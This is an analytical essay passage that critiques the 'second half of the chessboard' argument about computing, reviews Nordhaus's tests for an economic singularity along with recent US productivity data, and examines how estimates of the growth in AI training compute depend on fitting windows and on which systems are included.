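Brynjolfsson and McAfee used the 2006 date to explain why computers had begun to surprise experts. In *Race Against The Machine* (2012), a summary of their e-book, they recall that the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had cited driving in traffic as a task that could not be automated and complex communication as one that was very hard for machines. Within a few years, Google had a driverless car, Lionbridge had software for instant translation, and IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Brynjolfsson and McAfee saw these as the first examples of what the second half of the chessboard would bring, and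 they expected the disruption of jobs to grow with each further doubling. In a talk quoted in 33rd Square's *Andrew McAfee on The Second Half of the Chessboard* (2015), McAfee said the date helped him understand why smartphones, self-driving cars and automatic translation were appearing.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's e-book says it is impossible to know exactly where we are on the board. Chapter 3 of *The Second Machine Age* (2014) describes the calculation as "just a fun little exercise" and accepts that readers could dispute both the starting year and the doubling time. But the 2012 summary leaves out the e-book's calculation and warning, while referring repeatedly to our moving deeper into the second half. *Moore's Law is still changing everything*, a strategy+business review of the 2014 book, reports without qualification that Brynjolfsson and McAfee believe we are in the second half.

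The driverless car is weaker evidence for the chessboard argument than it seems. According to the review, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for autonomous vehicles over 150 miles of desert in 2004, and the best vehicle covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005, 19 months later, five vehicles finished a similar course. Computing power had doubled about once in that time. Better software, sensors and testing are a more likely explanation for the improvement than that one doubling.

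### Other starting years and doubling times

Several other starting years are at least as defensible as 1958. Physicists at Bell Labs built the first transistor in 1947, Moore published his forecast in 1965, and Intel released the first microprocessor in 1971. The table shows when 32 doublings end for each starting year.

| Starting year | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947, first transistor | 1979 | 1995 | 2011 |
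| 1958, official investment category | 1990 | 2006 | 2022 |
| 1965, Moore's article | 1997 | 2013 | 2029 |
| 1971, first microprocessor | 2003 | 2019 | 2035 |

The dates range from 1979 to 2035. Even with the starting year fixed at 1958, they range from 1990 to 2022, because each month added to the doubling time delays the result by 32 months. The year 1958 is also an odd starting point for a claim about machines. It is when statisticians gave computers their own category, which has little to do with how powerful computers were, and companies had been buying them since the early 1950s.

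Many of these dates would have seemed right in hindsight. Businesses rushed onto the web around 1995, Watson won its quiz match in 2011, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. An author who had chosen any of those years could have pointed to new products as early results of the second half. The products that followed 2006 are therefore weak evidence that the second half began that year.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee also write in the 2012 summary that computers had become thousands of times more powerful in 30 years, which implies a much later date. If "thousands" literally means between 1,000 and 10,000, computing power doubled every 27 to 36 months, and 32 doublings from 1958 would end between 2030 and 2054. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were probably speaking loosely, but doubling every 18 months would have produced a millionfold gain in 30 years, about ten doublings more than a thousandfold gain.

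### Counting from a single transistor

The doublings can be counted literally, in transistors per chip. Moore's graph began in 1959 with a single transistor, which can represent the grain on the first square of the chessboard. After 32 doublings, a chip would have 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, transistors, matching the number of grains on the 33rd square, the first of the second half.

AMD's Tahiti graphics chip had slightly more than 2^32 transistors. Guru3D's *ASUS Radeon HD 7970 DirectCU II review* gives the count as 4,312,711,873, which is 0.4 percent above 2^32. AMD launched the card containing the chip on 22 December 2011 and put it on sale on 9 January 2012 (AMD 2011). Nvidia's rival GTX 580 had a little over 3 billion transistors, according to TechSpot. Processors therefore reached 32 doublings around 2012, and 32 doublings in 53 years implies a doubling time of about 20 months.

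The result is six years later than Brynjolfsson and McAfee's. One of those years comes from starting in 1959 instead of 1958, and the other five from the longer doubling time. Memory chips can hold more transistors than processors, so counting them would give an earlier date and a shorter doubling time.

Nothing unusual happened when Tahiti crossed into the second half. It was a chip for playing computer games, sold in a $549 card. Its rival, the GTX 580, was arguably the more consequential chip of 2012. Researchers used two of them to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. By this count, the GTX 580 was still on the last square of the first half.

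In the literal version, the result also depends heavily on what one grain stands for. Starting in 1971 changes the unit as well as the year, because the first microprocessor already had 2,300 transistors. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* compares it with Intel's Pentium 4 of November 2000, which had 42 million. The Pentium 4 is on square 26 if one grain is a single transistor, but on square 15 if one grain is the first microprocessor.

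| One grain | Level after 32 doublings | When processors reached it |
|---|---|---|
| A single transistor, 1959 | 4.3 billion | About 2012 |
| Moore's cheapest chip, with 50 components, 1965 | 215 billion | 2026 |
| Intel's 4004, with 2,300 transistors, 1971 | 9.9 trillion | Not by 2026 |

These dates exclude Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, which passed 215 billion transistors earlier. The company's 2024 chip has 4 trillion transistors, still well short of the last level in the table.

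### Why no square is special

Better data could not fix the calculation, because an exponential curve has no point where its behaviour changes. Each doubling takes the same time, whether it falls on the fifth square of the chessboard or the fiftieth.

The date of the halfway square depends on how much computing one grain represents. If a grain stands for k times as much computing as before, the quantity reaches both one grain and the 33rd square log2(k) doublings later. Making the grain a thousand times larger delays the second half of the chessboard by about ten doublings, or 15 years at 18 months each, even though the history of computers is the same.

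If the first grain stands for less computing power, the 32nd doubling comes earlier. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus started from a person calculating by hand. By the mid-2000s, computers had improved on that by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. This is 41 to 46 doublings, which puts computers in the sixth of the board's eight rows at about the time Brynjolfsson and McAfee had them just entering the fifth.

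The size of the board is arbitrary too. The number 32 is half of a chessboard's 64 squares, but nobody knows how many doublings computing will go through in all. If Kurzweil had told the story with the 100-square board used in international draughts, the calculation would have been 1958 + 50 × 1.5 = 2033.

Graphs can lead to a similar mistake. Malone (2014) argued in *What will tech come up with next?* that Moore's law had followed a gentle slope for 40 years and then began to turn almost straight up in about 2005, when chips reached a billion transistors. Every exponential looks like this on a linear scale, with the bend a fixed number of doublings before the end of the graph. The curve reaches a tenth of its final height 3.3 doublings before the end, or 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. A graph that ends in 2014 therefore seems to take off around 2007, and one that ends in 1994 around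 1987.

Writers who use the chessboard analogy also emphasize the size of the late doublings. A 2013 essay in *The Economist*, which Timothy Taylor quotes on his blog Conversable Economist, described each step on the second half of the board as a jolt equal to all the earlier ones put together. The same is true of the first half, where, for example, the fourth square holds eight grains and the first three hold seven in total.

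### A threshold for each use

The best reply to this objection appears in the same essay. Every doubling is the same ratio, but people care about absolute amounts, so doubling a capacity makes no difference while it is too small to be useful. Once it matters at all, a few more doublings can make it matter a great deal. For example, twice the computing needed to translate a sentence badly might translate it well.

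The reply is correct, and the emperor illustrates it. He runs out when the debt exceeds the wheat he owns. An emperor with 1,000 tonnes would run out on the 34th square, and one with today's entire world harvest, about 840 million tonnes, would run out on the 54th. If the inventor had asked for 50-kilogram sacks instead of grains, the same two emperors would have run out on the 15th and 34th squares. The square on which an emperor runs out therefore depends on how much wheat he owns and on the unit the inventor chose.

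Uses of computing have thresholds of the same kind. Suppose the computing for some task costs C0 on the date t0, this cost halves every d years, and buyers will pay up to V. By the date formula, the task becomes worth doing at

T = t0 + d × log2(C0/V)

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross described such a case in a 2007 talk, *Shaping the future*. He estimated that a continuous video record of everything a person sees in a year would take about 10 terabytes. Flash memory then cost about ten euros per gigabyte, so storing a year's record would have cost about 100,000 euros. Stross expected ten euros to buy 100 times as much memory each decade, which is a doubling time of 18 months. The cost would then fall to 1,000 euros in 2017 and ten euros in 2027. He thought the first users might be police officers, who need evidence, and people with early Alzheimer's disease, who need help remembering.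 A buyer willing to pay 1,000 euros would start ten years before one willing to pay only ten, so even a single use would begin at different dates for different buyers.

To apply this to driverless cars, Watson or translation, a forecaster would need to know how much computing each one needs and what it is worth to its users. Other requirements may matter more than computing. Waymo, Google's sister company, did not open rides without a safety driver to the public in Phoenix until 2020, 15 years after vehicles first finished the desert course, because carrying passengers in traffic requires far greater reliability.

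The formula uses only the present cost, the price that buyers will pay and the doubling time, so reaching the 32nd square doesn't affect the forecast. The date is the same whether computing has doubled 20 times since 1958 or 40. A general turning point could still exist if many valuable uses needed about the same amount of computing. Brynjolfsson and McAfee would have had to show that many uses did need similar amounts and that computers reached that level around 2006, and they could not establish either by counting squares.

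The reply also assumes that additional computing keeps producing useful results in proportion. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge considered a less hopeful possibility, in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

effectiveness = a × log2(Q)

where a is a constant. Each doubling then adds the same amount, a, and the second half of the chessboard brings exactly as much improvement as the first. Stross gave a reason why something like this can happen. The work needed to solve an interesting problem often grows much faster than the problem itself. If each extra item in a problem doubles the work, a computer that is twice as fast can handle one more item, and 32 doublings allow only 32 more.

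### The argument of November 2011

The e-book's chessboard passage impressed two well-known American bloggers. In ThinkProgress' *The Back Half Of The Chessboard*, Matt Yglesias wrote that it had changed his thinking, and that the changes of the next 20 years should dwarf those between 1991 and 2011. At 18 months per doubling, computing power grows about 10,000-fold in each period. His forecast therefore follows only if the effects depend on the amount of computing power added, not on the factor by which it grows.

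Two years before publishing his Lake Michigan illustration, Drum predicted that AI would go from 10 percent of a human brain's power to 100 percent and seem to have come from nowhere. That step takes 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each, the same as the step from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the later step surprises people more, it is because a machine with a tenth of a brain's power is still below the threshold at which people find much use for it.

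Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, replied that Yglesias and Drum had admired the weakest part of the book. Frase took his argument from Stross's talk. The top speed of travel rose slowly at first, climbed fastest between 1920 and 1950, and levelled off after 1970. People who extended the curve in 1950 expected flying cars and voyages to other planets. Few of them were watching information technology, where the large improvements came. Stross expected chips to follow the same path, with the growth in components stopping when parts approached the size of atoms. Frase argued that someone on the early part of an S-curve cannot distinguish it from an exponential, so a long run of doublings does not guarantee more.

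The mathematics of S-curves confirms that Frase was right about the evidence, but the same ambiguity means early data can't show that a ceiling is close. Frase thought a succession of overlapping S-curves could keep the economy as a whole growing exponentially, so he wasn't predicting stagnation. He also thought Yglesias and Drum, by extending a familiar trend, were underestimating how strange the future would be.

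Transistor counts have kept growing since then, but have taken longer than 18 months to double. Between Tahiti in 2012 and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra in 2025, the count doubled about every 28 months. Had it doubled every 18 months, it would have reached 1.7 trillion by 2025. In HRD's *With the dot-com revolution of 1994-2004 long dead, how will our economy*, a critic of Brynjolfsson and McAfee objected that chips had been falling behind Moore's law since 2005, and that the price of computing and communications equipment, relative to its performance, had fallen fastest in the late 1990s. Dennard scaling, which had made smaller transistors faster, also ended around 2006. The slowdown therefore began at about the time that, by Brynjolfsson and McAfee's count, computing entered the second half of the chessboard.

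Slower gains in performance need not reduce a technology's effects. *Speed is not the only measure of progress* quotes a reply to Stross in which the writer Alex Harrowell argued that civil aviation became interesting to economists and sociologists only after aircraft had stopped getting faster. Ticket prices, which determined how many people flew, kept falling after speeds levelled off, and cheap airlines made flying ordinary. Stross's own figures support Harrowell's argument. The average American travelled about 340 miles by rail in 1900 and 16,000 miles by road and air in 2007.

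Drum later adopted a threshold of this kind. In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), he guessed that affordable computers with the power of a human brain were about a decade away and true AI two or three decades away, with software almost certainly the limiting factor. By affordable he meant within the budgets of tens of thousands of AI researchers, because he expected work on software to speed up greatly once it was no longer limited to the one or two hundred researchers with gigantic budgets. AI advanced faster than he guessed, and companies with gigantic budgets built the leading systems of 2026.

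## Whether economic data show accelerating growth

Growth in US productivity, or output per hour of work, fell by half in the mid-2000s, at about the time computing entered the second half of the chessboard by Brynjolfsson and McAfee's count. Productivity growth largely determines how fast a country's income per person can grow. Computing power kept doubling, but economic growth did not accelerate for at least a decade.

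Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out how an accelerating economy would show up in the data and checked American figures for the signs. He uses "singularity" for a rapid acceleration driven by information technology, and dates it to the year when economic growth passes 20 percent. He first circulated the paper in 2015, and when he published it in a journal (Nordhaus 2021), he still tentatively concluded that the singularity is not near.

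### Computing's share of spending

Fast growth in one sector speeds up the whole economy only if that sector keeps or increases its share. Nordhaus points out that consumers need food as well as information, and that producers also need labour, energy and materials. Whether computing's share grows or shrinks depends on how readily people switch to it as it gets cheaper.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When the price of computing falls by 1 percent relative to everything else, buyers increase the amount of computing they buy, relative to everything else, by about σ percent. If σ is above 1, the larger quantity outweighs the lower price and computing's share of spending rises. If σ is below 1, the share falls. For a constant σ,

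computing spending / other spending = starting ratio × R^(σ − 1)

where R is the number of times cheaper computing has become relative to everything else.

Suppose computing starts with 5 percent of spending and its relative price halves every five years. Productivity grows 1 percent a year in the rest of the economy and about 15 percent in computing. Total consumption then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by each sector's share of spending.

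| Elasticity | Computing's share at the start, after 20 years and after 40 | Total growth per year at the same dates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5%, 1.3%, 0.3% | 1.7%, 1.2%, 1.0% |
| 1 | 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.7%, 1.7%, 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 5%, 17%, 46% | 1.7%, 3.4%, 7.3% |

After 20 years, computing is 16 times cheaper in every row. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy four times as much of it relative to other things, so their relative spending on it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 64 times as much, and their relative spending quadruples. The doubling time is the same in every row, so even with a perfect forecast of computing, no one could tell whether the economy will speed up.

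In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described how sectors whose productivity barely grows take a rising share of spending and pull down average productivity growth, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Nordhaus uses the term "growth euphoria" for the opposite case, in which sectors with fast productivity growth take a rising share and pull the average up.

### Computers as an input to production

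Even with an elasticity of 1.5, total growth in this example cannot exceed the computing sector's 15 percent rate. Nordhaus found that growth can rise without limit only if businesses can substitute computers for labour in production. The economy then uses computers to produce more computers.

He shows this with a standard growth model in which output, Y, depends on labour and on effective capital, A × K. Here K is the amount of information capital, such as computers and software, and A is the productivity of each unit. If the elasticity between capital and labour stays above 1, labour matters less and less, and output eventually becomes proportional to A × K. Suppose A grows at a constant rate h, businesses invest a fraction s of output, and capital doesn't wear out. Capital then grows at the rate s × Y/K, and

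growth rate of output = h + s × Y/K

Because Y/K is proportional to A, it also grows at the rate h. The second term therefore rises exponentially, and the economy's growth rate soon does too. Total output then shows the double exponential growth that Kurzweil claimed for computing.

In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, A rises 10 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ends up with almost all income, but by year 80 wages are rising 200 percent a year, because labour receives a tiny share of an enormous and fast-growing total. *Failed Singularity Model*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, observes that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. With an elasticity below 1, growth in output per person declines to zero, however quickly computers improve.

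### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus first looked for signs of accelerating growth in consumer spending. He used official American data on spending and prices since 1929 for 89 categories, from housing to food, to test whether people spent a larger share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper. They generally spent a slightly smaller share, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six digital categories, including telephones and internet services, did gain share as their combined price fell, but the statistical analysis showed no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them.

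He then ran six tests on the production side. One uses total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent estimates | Ambiguous, close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | Total factor productivity by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
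| Rising share of income going to capital | National income, 1948–2015 | Positive: 80 percent around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Private capital since 1960 | Negative: the ratio fell slowly |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Value of private assets, 1960–2012 | Positive: 80 percent more than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | Productivity of other industries to 2014 | Negative |

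The elasticity matters most because whether it is above or below 1 determines how the model behaves, but the data on this are inconclusive. Estimates for information capital alone tend to be above 1, but the elasticity for equipment may have fallen below 1 since 2000.

Nordhaus uses the last test to answer an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that Silicon Valley was producing an explosion of productivity that the statistics missed. Nordhaus reasoned that if the computers that businesses used were much better than the official figures recorded, industries outside information technology would be getting more output from the same measured inputs. He found no broad sign of this. The test would miss benefits that go straight to consumers, such as a better phone, and Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate some of those.

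*[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the published article, lists two further signs: a rapid fall in the price of capital goods and faster wage growth. Capital goods other than computers had become cheaper only slowly, and wage growth had slowed.

### A crossing date in 2100 or 2215

Nordhaus estimated dates from the two positive results by extending their trends. He set the threshold for capital's share of income at 80 percent because economic growth in his simulation passes 20 percent a year at about that point. Capital's share had risen 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80 percent in about 2100, or up to 20 years earlier or later depending on which years he included. These figures imply a share of about 40 percent in 2015.

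The date is much less certain than that margin suggests. Nordhaus also reports that capital's share had risen only about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and at that rate the crossing moves to about 2215. So fitting the trend to data that start ten years earlier delays the projected singularity by more than a century.

Newer data move the date in the opposite direction. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that labour received 53.0 percent of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. That leaves 47 percent for capital, broadly defined.

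| Trend | Points per year | Capital's share reaches 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1990, extended from 2015 | 0.2 | About 2215 |
| Since 2000, extended from 2015 | 0.47 | About 2100 |
| From 2015 to 2026, extended from 2026 | 0.6 | About 2080 |

The last row is rough because statisticians have revised the national accounts since Nordhaus wrote. The threshold is also uncertain, since it comes from a single simulation with one set of assumptions. A straight-line projection assumes that the share will not rise faster over time, although the test is meant to detect acceleration. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive and warns that nobody understands well why capital's share has risen. His measure of capital income includes depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed, and some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share across the wider economy to housing.

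The projected date for information capital is even later. At its 1960–2012 growth rate, its share of all capital would not reach 80 percent within a century. Most of the increase came from intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. These shares are based on market value, so an elasticity below 1 would cause such a fall as computers got cheaper.

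These tests are good evidence that no acceleration was under way by 2014, but weaker evidence about later decades, because the elasticity can change with the technology. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots. Data on machines that assisted workers may therefore be of little use for predicting the effects of machines that can replace them. Other economists have answered that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines could automate tasks faster than new ones appear, though he calls this highly speculative.

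Whether growth appears to be accelerating also depends on the historical period chosen. One participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data. Productivity growth has slowed since the 1950s, but it is clearly faster than before the industrial revolution, so a forecaster who looks at several centuries sees acceleration. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report from the funder Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), concluded that economic considerations give no good reason to dismiss explosive growth this century.

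### Productivity before and after 2006

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) reports that productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. Average growth across the 29 fell from 2.3 to 1.1 percent a year. The financial crisis doesn't explain this, because nearly all the slowdowns remain even after excluding 2008 and 2009.

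The table combines their American figures with later ones reported by The Tribune, which cover businesses outside farming.

| Period | Productivity growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 2005–2016 | 1.3% | 54 years |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 33 years |

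U.S. productivity growth has clearly recovered since 2019, though not to its 1995–2004 pace. How strong the recovery looks depends on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, measured growth from the start of 2023 and found a rate of 2.7 percent a year through the third quarter of 2025, almost as fast as in 1995–2004.

Quarterly productivity figures are too noisy to show a trend. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and the bureau later raised that to 2.1 percent. The third-quarter figure may also rise, because the government has since raised its estimate of economic growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously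 Estimated In Q3* (2026).

Annual figures show no steady acceleration. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a report in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet, gives revised growth of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, and slightly lower growth over the latest four quarters.

### Modest gains or late ones

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the slow productivity growth after 2004 was normal. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise his case, productivity growth has been in long-run decline, and the boom that information technology produced between 1995 and 2004 was a one-off. In his 2016 history of American growth, Gordon attributes the decline to a shortage of fundamental inventions. Electricity, running water and the car changed almost every part of daily life, while digital technology has mainly changed communication, entertainment and the handling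 of information. He expects progress to continue at the new, lower rate.

Other evidence available when Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote also suggested that growth was not accelerating. Research productivity was falling in many fields, so each further advance took more effort. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year, which lowered projected annual output at the end of the period by almost $600 billion.

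Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations for slow growth at a time of impressive technology. Hopes for the technology might be false, the statistics might miss the gains, or a few firms might be capturing the gains and wasting much of them in the fight to get them. They preferred the fourth explanation, delay. A technology with many uses has to spread widely before it affects national figures, and firms also have to work out what else they need, which may include new skills, new procedures and further inventions. The more far-reaching the technology, the longer this takes.

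National statistics miss much of that complementary investment. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to redesign its operations around AI. Sales fall by 10 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, even though the ten are building something valuable. Later they return to ordinary work, and everyone produces 20 percent more than before the project. Measured productivity then jumps by a third. Because the statistics never counted the redesign as investment, they understate progress during the project and overstate it afterwards.

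This explains a delayed boom better than it explains the slowdown. Worldwide investment in private AI companies was only $589 million in 2012, so firms reorganising around AI can hardly have held back the American economy from 2005. Reorganising around earlier kinds of computing might have held it back, but firms had also been doing that during the boom.

Gordon predicts that output per hour will grow about 1.3 percent a year, while the lag explanation implies that growth will recover at some point. Output per hour has grown 2.2 percent a year since late 2019 and is about 6 percent higher than it would be at Gordon's rate, which is evidence against his forecast. Growth has also exceeded the Congressional Budget Office's forecast, which the office lowered just before growth picked up.

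The recovery is weaker evidence that AI is the cause. It was under way in early 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most firms could have reorganised around it. The pandemic also changed where people worked and which businesses survived, which could explain some of the recovery. The lag explanation gives no date for when growth should rise, so slow growth in any particular year could not have refuted it. Several more years of growth above 2 percent, with the largest gains in industries that use AI heavily, would be much stronger evidence.

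None of the recent figures resembles a singularity. Growth would have to rise about ninefold, from 2.2 percent, to reach Nordhaus's 20 percent. But the recent rate doesn't rule out the early part of his model, because acceleration starts slowly. In the spending example above, even an elasticity of 1.5 raises growth only from 1.7 to 3.4 percent in 20 years.

### From more code to more software

Software development is a small-scale example of how a large increase in one input can lead to a much smaller increase in the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose study MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. That is up to about 1.5 doublings in coding activity and less than 0.4 of a doubling in releases.

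This could happen because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on design, testing, review and deciding what to build. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77, so the same team can produce 30 percent more releases. These hours are invented to fit the result, and other explanations are possible, such as developers writing more code for each release.

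If the explanation is right, better coding tools alone will soon do little more to increase releases. Instant coding would still leave 64 hours of other work, so releases could rise by at most 56 percent. This is the low-elasticity case again, in which the slow part of the work increasingly limits output. The limit would disappear if AI also took over the design, testing and review, and it would rise if firms found ways to release software with less of that work.

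## The growth of AI training compute since 2012

The amount of computing used to train the largest AI systems was growing about tenfold a year, while American productivity was growing by little more than 1 percent a year. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would be almost two million times larger than any publicly known run.

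### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems. The earliest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the latest were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind used to master Go and other board games in late 2017. The rest included other image networks, translation and speech systems, and programs that played Atari games and Dota 2.

They estimated training compute in two ways. For AlexNet, they counted the operations needed to process 1.2 million images 90 times. They also multiplied the speed of its two graphics chips by the five or six days of training, assuming the chips ran at a third of their rated speed. Both methods give about 5 × 10^17 operations. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as many, or about 1.5 × 10^23.

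The compute estimates are meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, which is close enough for estimating the doubling time. A 300,000-fold rise is 18.2 doublings, so a threefold error at one end would change the doubling time by only about a tenth.

The choice of systems matters more. OpenAI plotted well-known results that had used a lot of computing for their time, which were not always the most important ones. It listed some that had used less separately, including the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The paper's model took about 8 × 10^18 operations to train, roughly a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

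OpenAI later corrected its comparison with Moore's law. The original text, quoted by AI Impacts, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for Moore's law, which would have produced a 12-fold increase over the period. The corrected text gives 3.4 months for training compute and two years for Moore's law, which would have produced a sevenfold increase. The 300,000-fold rise in training compute was 25,000 times as large as the 12-fold increase and 43,000 times as large as the sevenfold one. Replacing the popular 18-month version of Moore's law with Moore's own 1975 rate of two years made the ratio 70 percent larger.

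### Chips, money and time

Moore's law describes a product that keeps improving, whereas training compute measures the size of a project:

training compute = P × K × L × u

Here P is price-performance, in operations per second per dollar of hardware; K is hardware spending; L is the length of the run in seconds; and u is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. Only P depends directly on progress in chips.

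OpenAI's calculations for two of the plotted systems show how much each source of growth contributed. The later of the two, Neural Architecture Search, was a 2016 Google project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design.

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400-fold | 8.6 |
| Trillion operations per second per chip | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7-fold | 1.4 |
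| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1-fold | 2.3 |
| Together | | | 5,400-fold | 12.4 |

Using more chips accounts for 70 percent of the doublings, and faster chips for 11 percent. Amodei and Hernandez likewise attributed the trend mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

Training compute cannot grow this fast indefinitely, because spending cannot outgrow the economy. OpenAI's "AI and Compute" estimated in 2018 that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, and it put the world's total hardware budget at $1 trillion a year. Going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings. If training compute doubles every 3.4 months and hardware price-performance doubles every 24 months, spending on runs of constant length has to double about every four months. At that rate, starting from 2018, a single run would have needed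 the world's entire hardware budget by early 2024.

OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could continue for several more years. Carey (2018) replied two months later that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. In 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser projected the costs and agreed that the trend was unsustainable. They added that hardware shortages and engineering difficulties might already be slowing it.

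*On AI and Compute*, a response to this debate, pointed out that a trend about to end can still pass an important threshold first. Carey had proposed one such threshold, the computing needed to run a human brain for 18 years. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, that is about 6 × 10^22 operations, which AlphaGo Zero had already exceeded. Using Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, it is about 6 × 10^24, only five doublings beyond AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, so passing the lower threshold had not produced anything like an 18-year-old's abilities.

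The growth had stalled before Carey wrote. According to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, the largest training run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold between the two systems.

### A longer record and a slower rate

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) presents a much larger dataset of 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to include learning, report experiments, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which recent systems were notable, because these had had little time to collect citations.

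Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law until around 2010 and several times faster afterwards. They placed the break in 2010, two years before AlexNet, because researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips by then. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the years and systems included in the fit.

| Fitting window | Systems | Doubling time | Thousandfold rise |
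|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | All | 21.3 months | 17.7 years |
| 1952–2011 | All | 19.6 months | 16.3 years |
| 2010–2022 | All | 5.6 months | 4.7 years |
| 2012–2022 | All | 5.7 months | 4.7 years |
| September 2012 to December 2017 | All | 3.7 months | 3.1 years |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | All | 4.5 months | 3.7 years |
| September 2015 to February 2022 | Largest only | 10.7 months | 8.9 years |

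Moving the break from 2010 to 2012 barely changes the estimated doubling time, but the end date of the data matters much more. When Sevilla and colleagues stopped their data in December 2017, as OpenAI had, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4, even with twice as many systems. The main problem with OpenAI's estimate was therefore its end date, not its small sample. Its data ended just after a few exceptionally large training runs, which made the fitted line steeper.

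Lines fitted separately to the two halves of the period after AlexNet both show faster growth than a line fitted to the whole period. This is possible because the line for the earlier half ends at about 10^21 operations, while the line for the later half starts 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. A forecaster who fitted either half alone would miss that drop and overestimate growth.

Sevilla and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the recent systems into two groups. From late 2015, they argue, companies began to train a few very large systems, such as AlphaGo, with budgets far beyond what earlier trends predicted. Compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every five to six months, while compute for the large ones started about a hundred times higher and doubled about every ten months. OpenAI had fitted one line through both groups. The split also explains why Lyzhov found almost no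 growth when he compared the largest runs of 2017 and 2020.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers partly built it into their method. They picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a cutoff that reproduced their selection. The cutoff was 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date, on a logarithmic scale. Lowering it to 0.54 moved 12 more systems into the large group and lengthened that group's doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The researchers also dropped a few systems with unusually low compute, mostly from new areas such as poker. They say they are not confident that the two groups are distinct.

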